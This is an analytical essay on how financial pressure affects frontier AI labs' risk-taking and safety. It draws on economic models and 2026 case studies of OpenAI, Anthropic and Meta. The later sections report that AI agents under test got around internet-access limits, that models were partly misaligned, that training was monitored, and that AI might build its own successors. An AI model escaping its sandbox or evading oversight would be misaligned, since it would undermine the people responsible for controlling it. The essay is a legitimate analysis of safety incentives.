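Unlike a borrower, who has usually already spent the money, a lab gets computing capacity in return for each payment. If it doesn't need the capacity, it may be able to rent it to someone else. Only the loss on that rental affects the owners' choices the way an old debt would.

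Suppose the company in the example owes 100 for capacity it doesn't need, and can sublet it for 80. Its net obligation is 20, so the owners prefer the safe project. If market rents halve, it recovers 40 and its net obligation rises to 60. The owners now prefer the gamble, even though the company has made no new commitments. Rents are most likely to fall when demand for AI is weaker than expected, which is also when the safe project would be worth less. Compute commitments that are harmless during a shortage can therefore create a strong incentive to gamble in a slump.

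Suppliers may also respond differently from lenders. Some own shares in the labs, so they would profit if a gamble succeeded and have less reason to object to it. Suppliers might renegotiate, since a failed lab would leave them with capacity they couldn't sell to anyone else at the original price.

The incentive should be weak while a lab's shares are valuable. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders still have a great deal to lose, despite its compute commitments. The incentive would be much stronger at a company whose shares had lost most of their value but whose contracts still had years to run.

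### How rivals with deep pockets can win

A richer rival can exploit a company's dependence on investors. In Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, investors worry that managers will not act in their interest. One remedy is to commit to stop funding the company if its results are poor. This gives managers a stronger reason to do well, but it also gives rivals a reason to make sure the company does badly.

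In a hypothetical example, a cash-rich company can cut its prices at a cost of 10, which raises a smaller lab's chance of poor results from 30% to 60%. If investors always abandon the lab after poor results, the price cut makes the lab's closure 30 percentage points more likely. If that closure is worth 50 to the richer company, the expected gain is 15, which exceeds the cost of 10 and makes the price cut worthwhile.

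Now suppose investors promise to keep funding the lab half the time after poor results. The richer company's expected gain falls to 7.5, so it doesn't change its prices. But the lab's managers have less to fear from doing badly. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances these two effects.

The rival can succeed without fooling anyone, by damaging the company's relationship with its creditors. An earlier version of the paper, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, assumes everybody knows that continuing the business would be profitable in every period. A good lab could therefore close because its investors had sensibly tied their support to its results.

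A large cash reserve protects a company because rivals gain little by causing it a bad year that it can easily survive. Anthropic's reserves protect it for now, while OpenAI still needs new money. Google could afford a long price war, but it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and guarantor, so it would share the losses if it drove Anthropic out of business. Google would lose less if OpenAI failed.

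If some companies can absorb losses, weak returns would change who is racing more than how fast the race goes. Labs that rely on outside investors would drop out or sell to another company, while companies with other sources of profit would carry on. The remaining companies might slow down because they had fewer rivals, or speed up because winning looked easier.

Theory is less clear about how a heavily indebted company would respond. Povel and Raith (2004) list three models in which debt makes firms compete more aggressively, two in which it makes them compete less aggressively, and one in which either can happen. A company may expand too fast if it ignores its worst outcomes because lenders would bear them, or it may raise prices because it needs cash soon, and lose customers it could have kept.

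### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

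A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

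s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because when μ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

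| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this example. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the team in second place. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. However, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and μ is small. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

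The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results can both hold if a leader in a single contest uses information about its rival to decide how many precautions to drop, while in a longer race the same information can reassure each firm that the other is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

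Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out money, but a shortage of it could affect the race in two opposite ways. A lab that would go bankrupt if it lost has more reason to dislike a rival's success, which the model calls enmity, and higher enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions. But bankruptcies would also reduce the number of teams. With full information and enmity of 1, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner and one moment of choice, but they show that financial trouble could make the race safer overall even if it made each lab less careful.

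How much care a company takes to prevent accidents also depends on why it might fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because its profits are too low or because it must pay for an accident. If low profits are the main threat, spending on precautions makes failure more likely, so the company takes too little care. If accident costs are the main threat, it may take more care than is efficient, because its owners want to protect future profits. Under this model, an AI lab that is short of revenue and faces little legal liability would take too little care.

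### What pushes the other way

Lenders can restrict what a borrower does through covenants, which are conditions written into a loan. Jensen and Meckling mention limits on dividends and further borrowing, and requirements to keep enough working capital. But to protect themselves completely, lenders would need rules for almost every decision and would practically have to run the company. They can far more easily use a covenant to stop a lab from paying cash to shareholders than to control which research it pursues. Lenders whose loans are guaranteed by Google or Broadcom also have less reason to watch the lab closely, although the guarantors have more reason to do so.

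Debt can also make owners invest too little. Suppose the company in the earlier example owes 100, and spending another 5 would raise the safe project's payoff from 90 to 98. The improvement is worth more than it costs, but the owners would refuse to pay for it because the lenders would receive the whole gain. Economists call this debt overhang. A lab in that position would struggle to raise new money even for sensible projects, so its obligations could slow it down.

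Founders who control a company may not want the gambles that would benefit its other shareholders. An investor who owns shares in many companies can absorb the loss of one, while a founder whose company fails could lose their job, most of their wealth and control of the company. Jensen and Meckling note that managers may avoid risking bankruptcy, even when shareholders would favour the risk, if lenders could then dismiss them. But control also lets founders ignore cautious shareholders. A founder who believes that AGI is close and that the winner will shape the future may take the gamble whether or not the company is in debt. Where founders have firm control, their beliefs probably affect how much risk the company takes more than its balance sheet does.

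Customers also give a lab some reason to avoid risky bets. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of computer buyers, who care whether the manufacturer survives because they need repairs and new software for years. A bank that builds its procedures around one lab's agents is in a similar position. If the lab visibly risks its survival, the bank may choose another supplier now.

A reputation for safety can have the same effect. Customers who cannot inspect a product rely on the maker's record, which gives the maker a reason to be careful. Trout reports that this incentive weakens as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. It also protects customers much better than it protects other people. A company might leave a lab whose agent deleted its files, but has less reason to leave one whose model helped a criminal attack somebody else.

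### The value of waiting

Uncertainty is a reason to delay spending that cannot be undone. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability, depending on demand, which will become clear in a year. Building now produces an average gain of 20. A company that waits can build if demand is strong and avoid the loss if it is weak, so it has a half chance of gaining 80. That is worth an average of 40 in a year's time, or about 36 today if the company discounts the future at 10%. Waiting is better by about 16, even though building now is profitable on average.

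Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting, because a company that waits can still build but doesn't have to. The advantage grows with uncertainty. If the data centre would be worth either 220 or 20, building now would still gain 20 on average, but waiting would be worth about 55. Waiting is worth even more when chips are improving rapidly, because 100 spent next year would buy more computing power.

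Competition reduces the value of waiting. The company in the first example should build now if the chance that a rival takes the whole market in the meantime exceeds about 45%. As in Doraszelski's race, whether it waits therefore depends on how much a latecomer can still earn. If cheaper models continue to catch up quickly, a lab loses little by waiting, but if early leads last, every lab will want to order chips before it knows whether it can sell their output.

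Building early can also give a lab the option to train a new kind of model as soon as researchers discover how, when it might otherwise have to wait a year or more for computing power. Wang and Chen argue that investors may reasonably pay for such growth options before any cash arrives, and that new general-purpose technologies usually need heavy investment before anyone can measure their benefits. They also cite research showing that steep rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely without necessarily reducing average returns. Early spending is easier to justify when the company could cancel or resell the capacity.

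### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. The best way to distinguish them is probably to compare companies and look at how behaviour changes after bad news.

| Mechanism | What one would see if it mattered | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overinvestment in a race | Companies follow rivals' spending, and weak revenue changes little unless expectations of the prize fall | Companies cut spending alone after weak results |
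| Risk-shifting | Labs with the largest obligations relative to their value turn to long shots when their prospects worsen | Labs with plenty of cash make the same bets |
| Deep pockets | Cash-rich companies cut prices or spend more when a rival needs new funding | Price cuts follow costs, whoever is raising money |
| Safety race | Labs test less when a close rival is about to release a model | Testing stays the same whether a lead is wide or narrow |
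| Covenants and reputation | Lenders restrict new commitments, and customers leave labs that look reckless or fragile | Lenders and customers look only at price |
| Value of waiting | Companies choose shorter contracts and delay orders as demand becomes less certain | Companies sign longer fixed contracts despite growing doubt |

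## Does financial pressure push labs toward riskier bets?

In the risk-shifting model, owners start to prefer gambles when their company's obligations are large compared with its value. If AI companies behave this way, the ones with the weakest finances should make the riskiest bets, and their bets should get riskier after bad news. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were in very different financial positions in late 2026, so comparing them gives a rough test.

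### What "riskier" can mean

A bet is financially risky if the company would struggle to pay for it after a disappointing year. It is technically risky if it depends on something nobody has built. It is a safety risk if it could hurt people outside the company.

A company can take any one of these risks without the others. Leasing data centres for 20 years to run today's chatbots is a big financial risk, although the technology already works. A team of five testing an unusual way to train models takes a technical risk that costs almost nothing. A lab that sold a proven hacking tool to anyone who asked could make a dependable profit while endangering many people. Financial and technical risks are easier to compare across companies than safety risks, because companies publish their goals and some of their accounts. Judging safety requires separate evidence about how a lab tests and releases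 its models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $17bn | $64.6bn |
| Operating result | $10.9bn loss (adjusted) | about $1.8bn profit (adjusted) | $13bn profit, after a $9.9bn legal charge |
| Latest growth | Run rate flat in October and November | Revenue up 45% on the previous quarter | Revenue up 26% on a year earlier |
| Cash and similar assets | over $100bn | about $210bn after its flotation | $82.4bn, with $83.7bn of debt |
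| Most ambitious goal | An automated AI researcher | AI that builds its own successors | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |

OpenAI is under the most pressure because it needs new investors to carry out its plans and has had trouble finding them. Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its costs, but it has signed enormous contracts for future years. Meta can fund most of its AI spending from advertising.

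### What OpenAI did under pressure

OpenAI announced its biggest long shot well before its growth stalled. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might fail completely at this goal. On the same day, OpenAI finished a corporate restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

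In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman told OpenAI staff to postpone work on advertising and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Competition had pushed the company away from quick revenue, but only until February 2026, when ChatGPT began showing advertisements. Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and promised to use it only as a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August, the advertising business had an annualized revenue of $1 billion, about 2% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

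Sales to businesses matter far more. OpenAI's president said in November that they now provided most of the company's revenue. OpenAI told Forlini that advertising was also "scaling rapidly". The company has made cybersecurity products a major focus through a programme called Daybreak, and it has cut prices to compete with cheaper Chinese models.

| What OpenAI did | How soon it could pay | Technical risk |
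|---|---|---|
| Put advertisements in ChatGPT | Within months | Low |
| Expanded sales to businesses | Within months | Low to moderate |
| Developed cybersecurity products | Probably within a year or two | Moderate |
| Cut prices | At once, if it keeps customers | Low |
| Designed its own AI chip | Several years, mainly by lowering costs | Moderate |
| Developed a consumer device | Several years | High |
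| Set out to automate AI research | Unknown | Very high |

Most of what OpenAI added in 2026 could bring in money soon. Advertising carries very little technical risk, because other internet companies have relied on it for decades. It is commercially risky, though, since many users were furious and Anthropic mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials. This evidence suggests that financial pressure made OpenAI's business more conventional.

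OpenAI also took on more financial risk, nearly doubling its forecast for 2026 cash burn. It doesn't publish how it divides its computing power between long-term research and products it can sell soon. If most of the extra cash went to research, advertising could be funding a larger gamble than before, but if most of it went to serving customers, OpenAI was mainly trying to increase revenue enough to cover its costs.

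Financial pressure may not explain the turn to business customers either. Anthropic had shown how much companies would pay for coding tools, and any competitor would have wanted a share of that market, however much cash it had.

### Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI

Anthropic has the strongest recent growth of the three and doesn't urgently need money, yet its technical goal is at least as ambitious as OpenAI's. In Mowshowitz's reading, its prospectus makes "closing the loop" the core of the business plan.

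Anthropic had explained the idea in June in *When AI builds itself*. In the company's early years, people wrote all the code for its models. They then started copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and later let coding agents write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, would reach what researchers call recursive self-improvement if it could design and train the next Claude. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet and might never happen, but that its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

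Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount, as the studies of programmers showed. But if AI did double the speed of one lab's research, that lab would make two years of progress in the time an unassisted competitor made one. The slower lab could then lose most of its best-paying business. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

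Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company based this on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next generation of models, and believed that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had once noticed a large increase in the speed of its research only after it happened. Anthropic said it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and it was considering a change to its safety policy to guarantee this.

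Fear of losing to rivals, the reason Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus, explains this plan better than debt does. Anthropic lost some ground in the third quarter, when its growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to an impressive release from OpenAI.

Anthropic has also taken large financial risks, but it did so after succeeding. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", and predicted that Anthropic would probably overtake OpenAI's revenue within a year, which it did. By the time it went public in November 2026, Anthropic had also signed about $900 billion of compute commitments. A struggling company could not have signed them, because suppliers and lenders would not have trusted it to pay. Financial pressure can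 therefore limit the financial risks a company takes, even if it makes the owners more willing to gamble.

The restraint came from outside, though, and these contracts could create pressure later. Mills reports that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Lenders might then demand early repayment, and the company could lose access to computing power. One missed payment could turn a manageable cash shortage into a crisis, which would give Anthropic's owners much stronger reasons to gamble than they had in 2026.

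### Meta pays for its gamble with advertising

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in August 2026. It can shop, book travel, and work with a user's email and calendar. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to a call transcript in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (东方财富网, 2026). He wants Muse to serve billions of people.

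Muse loses money for now. Most people use it free, and Meta plans to earn commission on what they buy and to sell subscriptions to heavy users and businesses. Fitzgerald quotes Meta's admission that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make Muse profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". If efficiency keeps improving quickly for a few more years, Meta expects Muse to become highly profitable. Meta gave no date for the first profit. The 东方财富网 summary of the call suggests AI products might start to add revenue in 2027 but would take longer to become a large business.

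A tenfold gain in efficiency might not be enough to make Muse profitable. Suppose Meta spends $40 a month serving a user who brings in $5. If the cost falls to $4, Meta makes $1 a month. But a cheaper and more capable agent would probably do more work for each person. If usage doubled, the cost would be $8, and Meta would lose $3.

Commission revenue would also have to grow enormously. Zuckerberg told investors that more than a quarter of Muse's users did something related to shopping, and that the average order was over $200. Even if 2.5 million people each placed a $200 order every month and Meta kept 3%, it would earn only $180 million a year. If Muse had a billion users and a quarter of them ordered at that rate, Meta would earn $18 billion a year. Meta plans $135 to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, although most of the equipment it is buying has other uses.

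Those other uses make the bet less risky financially. Meta can use its chips to improve how it selects posts and advertisements, and Zuckerberg said the company had not yet found a limit to how much computing power that work could use. Meta has also begun selling its models to other businesses. Zuckerberg said he couldn't predict which of these efforts would grow fastest, but he thought at least one would probably do better than expected.

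Meta's advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, and Zuckerberg told investors that this business could pay for Muse's early growth. That is becoming harder, because free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta is moving money into AI from virtual reality, an earlier risky bet. In January 2027 it will also create a class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, though Meta said it had no specific plan to raise money this way.

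Meta shows that a company with a large, profitable business can make a riskier product bet than a lab that is short of cash. OpenAI added advertising to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already used, while Meta launched a money-losing agent that it intends to offer to billions of people before showing that the agent can pay for itself. Founder control fits this better than risk-shifting does. Zuckerberg can act on his beliefs about superintelligence whether or not other shareholders agree, and Meta's advertising business provides the money to do so.

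### Do agents and AGI exist to justify valuations?

Sceptics instead argue that today's products could never justify what investors have paid, so AI companies promise agents and AGI to make the investment look reasonable. A lab then has to spend money pursuing what it promised. If it told investors it would automate research, it would find it hard to tell them a year later that it preferred to sell chatbots.

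Coding agents don't fit this explanation well because customers were spending heavily on them. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $55 billion by the end of March. Anthropic, whose strongest business is coding, more than tripled its run rate from $9 billion, accounting for at least $18 billion of the roughly $25 billion increase.

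You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Below such a threshold, a tool makes so many mistakes that checking its work takes longer than doing the work without it. A modest improvement can then make the tool worth using all day. The sharp rise in spending on Claude Code at He and colleagues' software company fits this explanation.

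ChatGPT set off a similar jump. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023, but its growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. You and Bye raise the possibility that coding agents will follow the same path, growing quickly at first and then more slowly as most programmers adopt them. There were signs of this by August. The two labs' combined revenue had nearly doubled in the first quarter, but took about four months to double again.

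Labs would then need to reach another threshold to keep growing as fast. You and Bye mention agents that can take on large projects or do office work far beyond programming. Either would be a natural next step for a company that had just made billions from coding agents, whatever its debts. But either would be a less certain bet than selling more of what already works, and a lab with heavy financial commitments cannot easily wait to see whether growth slows.

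The table shows the revenue each lab would need in five years to give investors a return of 10% a year, starting from Anthropic's value at its flotation and the value OpenAI was seeking in its latest funding round. The figures assume that by then each lab resembles a mature software company, keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and is worth 25 times that profit.

| | Starting value | Value needed in five years | Revenue needed in five years | Multiple of latest run rate |
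|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5tn | $2.42tn | $387bn | 4.8 |
| OpenAI | $1.25tn | $2.01tn | $322bn | 6.4 (4.6 counting partner sales in full) |

The two labs would together need about $700 billion a year, which doesn't obviously require AGI. You and Bye argue that if the labs' combined revenue passed $300 billion in the next year and models kept improving quickly until then, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stopped. Customers would still be learning to use the existing models.

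The calculation is generous to the labs in other ways. It assumes a 25% profit margin, but OpenAI is currently far from profitable, and competition from cheap models could keep margins low permanently. It also ignores any new shares the labs sell to pay their bills. An investor who doubts that ordinary AI products can earn such margins would need to believe in something more dramatic to pay these prices. This matters most for OpenAI, because its run rate has stopped rising and it has to persuade investors that something will restart growth, while Anthropic can point to how fast it is already growing.

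So the sceptics' account fits some bets much better than others. Coding agents had real sales, so labs did not need to invent a story about them. Muse has many users but little proven revenue. Nobody can yet buy an automated AI researcher that replaces a lab's own staff, so the value of that goal depends almost entirely on expectations.

The proven product and the long shot overlap, because a model that can work for a whole day on a customer's software can also write and run experiments for the lab that made it. The company in the risk-shifting example had to choose between a safe project and a gamble, but much of a lab's spending on coding pays for both. A lab could therefore move a long way toward automating its own research without deciding to gamble on it.

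### Do AGI claims grow louder around fundraising?

Some labs have made announcements about AI close to major financial or corporate events, and the timing can look suspicious. Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO at the start of June 2026 and published *When AI builds itself* three days later. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* argues that the alarming message was a sales strategy. Anthropic then strengthened its warning about self-improvement on 2 November, sixteen days before pricing its shares. Meta released its statement about "personal superintelligence" and its plan for a new class of shares on the same day, and Altman announced OpenAI's research goal on the day of the company's restructuring.

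But AI companies raise money so often that almost anything they publish will be close to a fundraising event. Anthropic spent 171 days of 2026 between its confidential filing and its first day of trading, so a statement made on a random day that year had a 47% chance of falling in that period. Three days is a much closer match, but Anthropic publishes often, and critics tend to notice only the statements that come at a convenient time. A fair test would compare how often claims about AGI appeared in busy and quiet fundraising periods over several years.

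The message was also an odd advertisement. Along with its warning in June, Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). A company that expects its technology to be so powerful might impress investors, but they would not normally welcome a proposal to delay its products.

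Securities law offers a more ordinary explanation for the statements in the prospectus. A company selling shares in the United States has to disclose the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out something important. If Anthropic's managers believed in October that AI might soon speed up its research dramatically, omitting this would have risked a lawsuit. IT之家 notes that sceptics still see such claims as promotion, because a prospectus is also meant to sell shares.

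Readers disagree about how starkly the prospectus described the risks. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Counting mentions of AGI would not resolve this, since one sentence about human extinction can affect readers more than a page about faster coding.

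Companies that need money don't always talk more about AGI. When Forlini asked OpenAI about its stalled revenue in December, while its funding round was still unfinished, the company described an "increasingly diversified business" and mentioned advertising and cybersecurity. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's third-quarter results, although both companies were spending more cash than they took in. Zuckerberg mentioned superintelligence repeatedly, though Meta had no immediate plan to raise money.

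Labs may also talk about AGI to attract researchers, not just investors. A commentary quoted by White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, argues that Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to create a "machine god" while seeing themselves as people who care about the dangers. By this account, OpenAI lost many of its best people to Anthropic after ChatGPT turned it into a consumer technology company. A lab that stopped talking about AGI might struggle to hire the people who could build it, which gives labs a reason to keep their goals ambitious whether they are rich or short of money.

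### How much can three companies prove?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have extreme technical goals despite very different finances, so a shortage of money cannot be the only reason for those goals and probably isn't the main one. In 2026, the clearest effect of financial pressure was to make OpenAI look harder for quick revenue. Financial risk increased most clearly at Anthropic, whose success persuaded others to build for it.

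Three companies are far too few for firm conclusions. Even if OpenAI, the most financially pressed of the three, had clearly made the boldest bets, that would happen by chance one time in three. The companies also differ in many ways besides money, and any of these differences could explain what they chose to build. For example, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and Meta has a founder whom shareholders cannot remove.

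The companies also react to each other, which makes the comparison less reliable. If pressure drove OpenAI to speed up its research, Anthropic might speed up too, for fear of losing. Both labs would then look equally ambitious, and researchers comparing them would wrongly conclude that pressure had no effect. Every frontier lab is in the race, so researchers can't use one outside it for comparison.

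Public goals are also a poor measure of risk, because announcing one takes little commitment. How a lab divides its computing power between research and customers would be more informative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for research and development as on running models for customers, so even the lab with the strongest sales was putting most of its computing budget into future models. Comparable figures for OpenAI, before and after its growth stalled, would show whether pressure led it to shift chips toward customers or toward the automated researcher. OpenAI would have to publish more about its finances to list its shares in 2027, but two months of flat revenue is too short a period to reveal much about how it responds to bad news.

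## Does financial pressure make labs less careful about safety?

It is hard to judge how careful a lab is about safety from its goals alone, because it can pursue an automated AI researcher carefully or carelessly. People usually worry that a lab short of money will release models sooner, test them less and fight rules that would slow it down. We can roughly check this by comparing what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, when both had to decide whether to slow down and their finances were very different.

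### How a shortage of money could weaken safety

Safety work takes computing power that a lab could use for other things. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded a system in which AI programs monitor its models during training and alert staff to unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to run those models about 17% less to make room for it. A lab that needed to save money could cut back on monitoring without its customers noticing.

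Testing also delays sales. Suppose a finished model would earn a lab $300 million a month, and two more months of testing would halve the chance of an accident that destroys the company, from 2% to 1%. The delay would lose the lab $600 million. If the company is worth $100 billion, the reduction in risk is worth $1 billion to its owners, so they gain by testing. If weak results have cut the company's value to $20 billion, the same reduction is worth only $200 million, and they gain by releasing the model at once, even though an accident would do just as much harm to everyone else.

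A law requiring two months of testing would cost both companies the same earnings, but the financially weaker one would find it harder to pay rent on its chips during the delay. That company would then have more reason to lobby against the law, unless the law delayed its rivals for longer.

In this example, the owners stop testing once the company is worth less than $60 billion. By the autumn of 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each, so both had a lot to lose from an accident. But the example leaves out competitors. If a two-month delay also meant losing its lead, even a rich lab might skip the tests, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a safety race.

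### OpenAI's two pauses

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed its development |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as critical and described safeguards for its release |
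| By 11 September | Had launched Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Announced a delay to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents under test got around limits on their internet access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the August slowdown was also due to a rule OpenAI had adopted in 2025. Under that rule, part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step, according to its *Path to Astra*.

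Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Altman told reporters that no single event had led to the decision. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reported that Altman cited a series of research findings that models were improving faster than expected and were misaligned to varying degrees, meaning they did not behave as their developers intended.

OpenAI said the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but they delayed sales much less. OpenAI launched Astra within five weeks of its first warning. In September, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the second pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

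Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger commercial sacrifice. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially useful. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company was also trying to raise money from private investors that month, and a lab that put fundraising first would probably have released the model.

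OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to train less, though. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was using so much computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Chips not training a model can serve customers instead. But 杨 reported that OpenAI was moving large amounts of computing power and many researchers to safety research and monitoring, so customers probably didn't get all the capacity the August pause freed.

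### Why the comparison with Anthropic is weak

OpenAI disclosed the August pause a few hours before news broke that Anthropic had overtaken it in quarterly revenue. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it had no need to slow its own training. Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset* (2026) described the two companies as having switched places on revenue and safety. If financial pressure made labs careless, one would expect OpenAI to be the less cautious of the two, because it had lower revenue and much larger losses.

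But a pause shows how a lab responded to a problem, not how careful it was beforehand. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company already had tools for detecting what a model intended to do. It had not used them in the test that led to the first incident because it had underestimated the model. A lab that had monitored all its tests from the start would have had less to fix, and might have looked less cautious that August because it had no reason to pause. Financial or competitive pressure could have contributed to OpenAI's lapse, although nobody has published evidence that it did.

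The labs also had different models and different rules. OpenAI's model might have been at the company's own critical threshold. Anthropic could honestly have reached a different conclusion if its models were less dangerous or its safeguards were better, but outsiders could not tell from the two announcements whether either was true.

Anthropic may have slowed down more than its statement suggests. 北京商报 reported that after the company had its own incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. This account comes from a single newspaper, but if it is right, both labs slowed some of their work, though Anthropic kept its most important training going.

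Employees also influenced the labs. Siddiqui describes resignations at OpenAI and widely shared warnings from former researchers in the weeks before the second pause. A lab that loses its best researchers falls behind, so even a manager who cared only about winning could find a short pause worthwhile if it helped keep them.

OpenAI had already begun both pauses when its run rate stopped growing in October, so the stall cannot have caused them. The pauses and the withheld model might have contributed to the stall, because customers had to wait longer for an improvement. In that case, caution would have weakened OpenAI's finances, and comparing the two labs' revenue in December would make it look as though having less money makes labs more careful.

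### The September call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a long post asking AI companies to voluntarily slow development of their most advanced models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. 李 reports that Amodei also committed Anthropic to bringing in independent evaluators, whatever other companies did. Altman supported the call, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing lab, wrote that Amodei was right. Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

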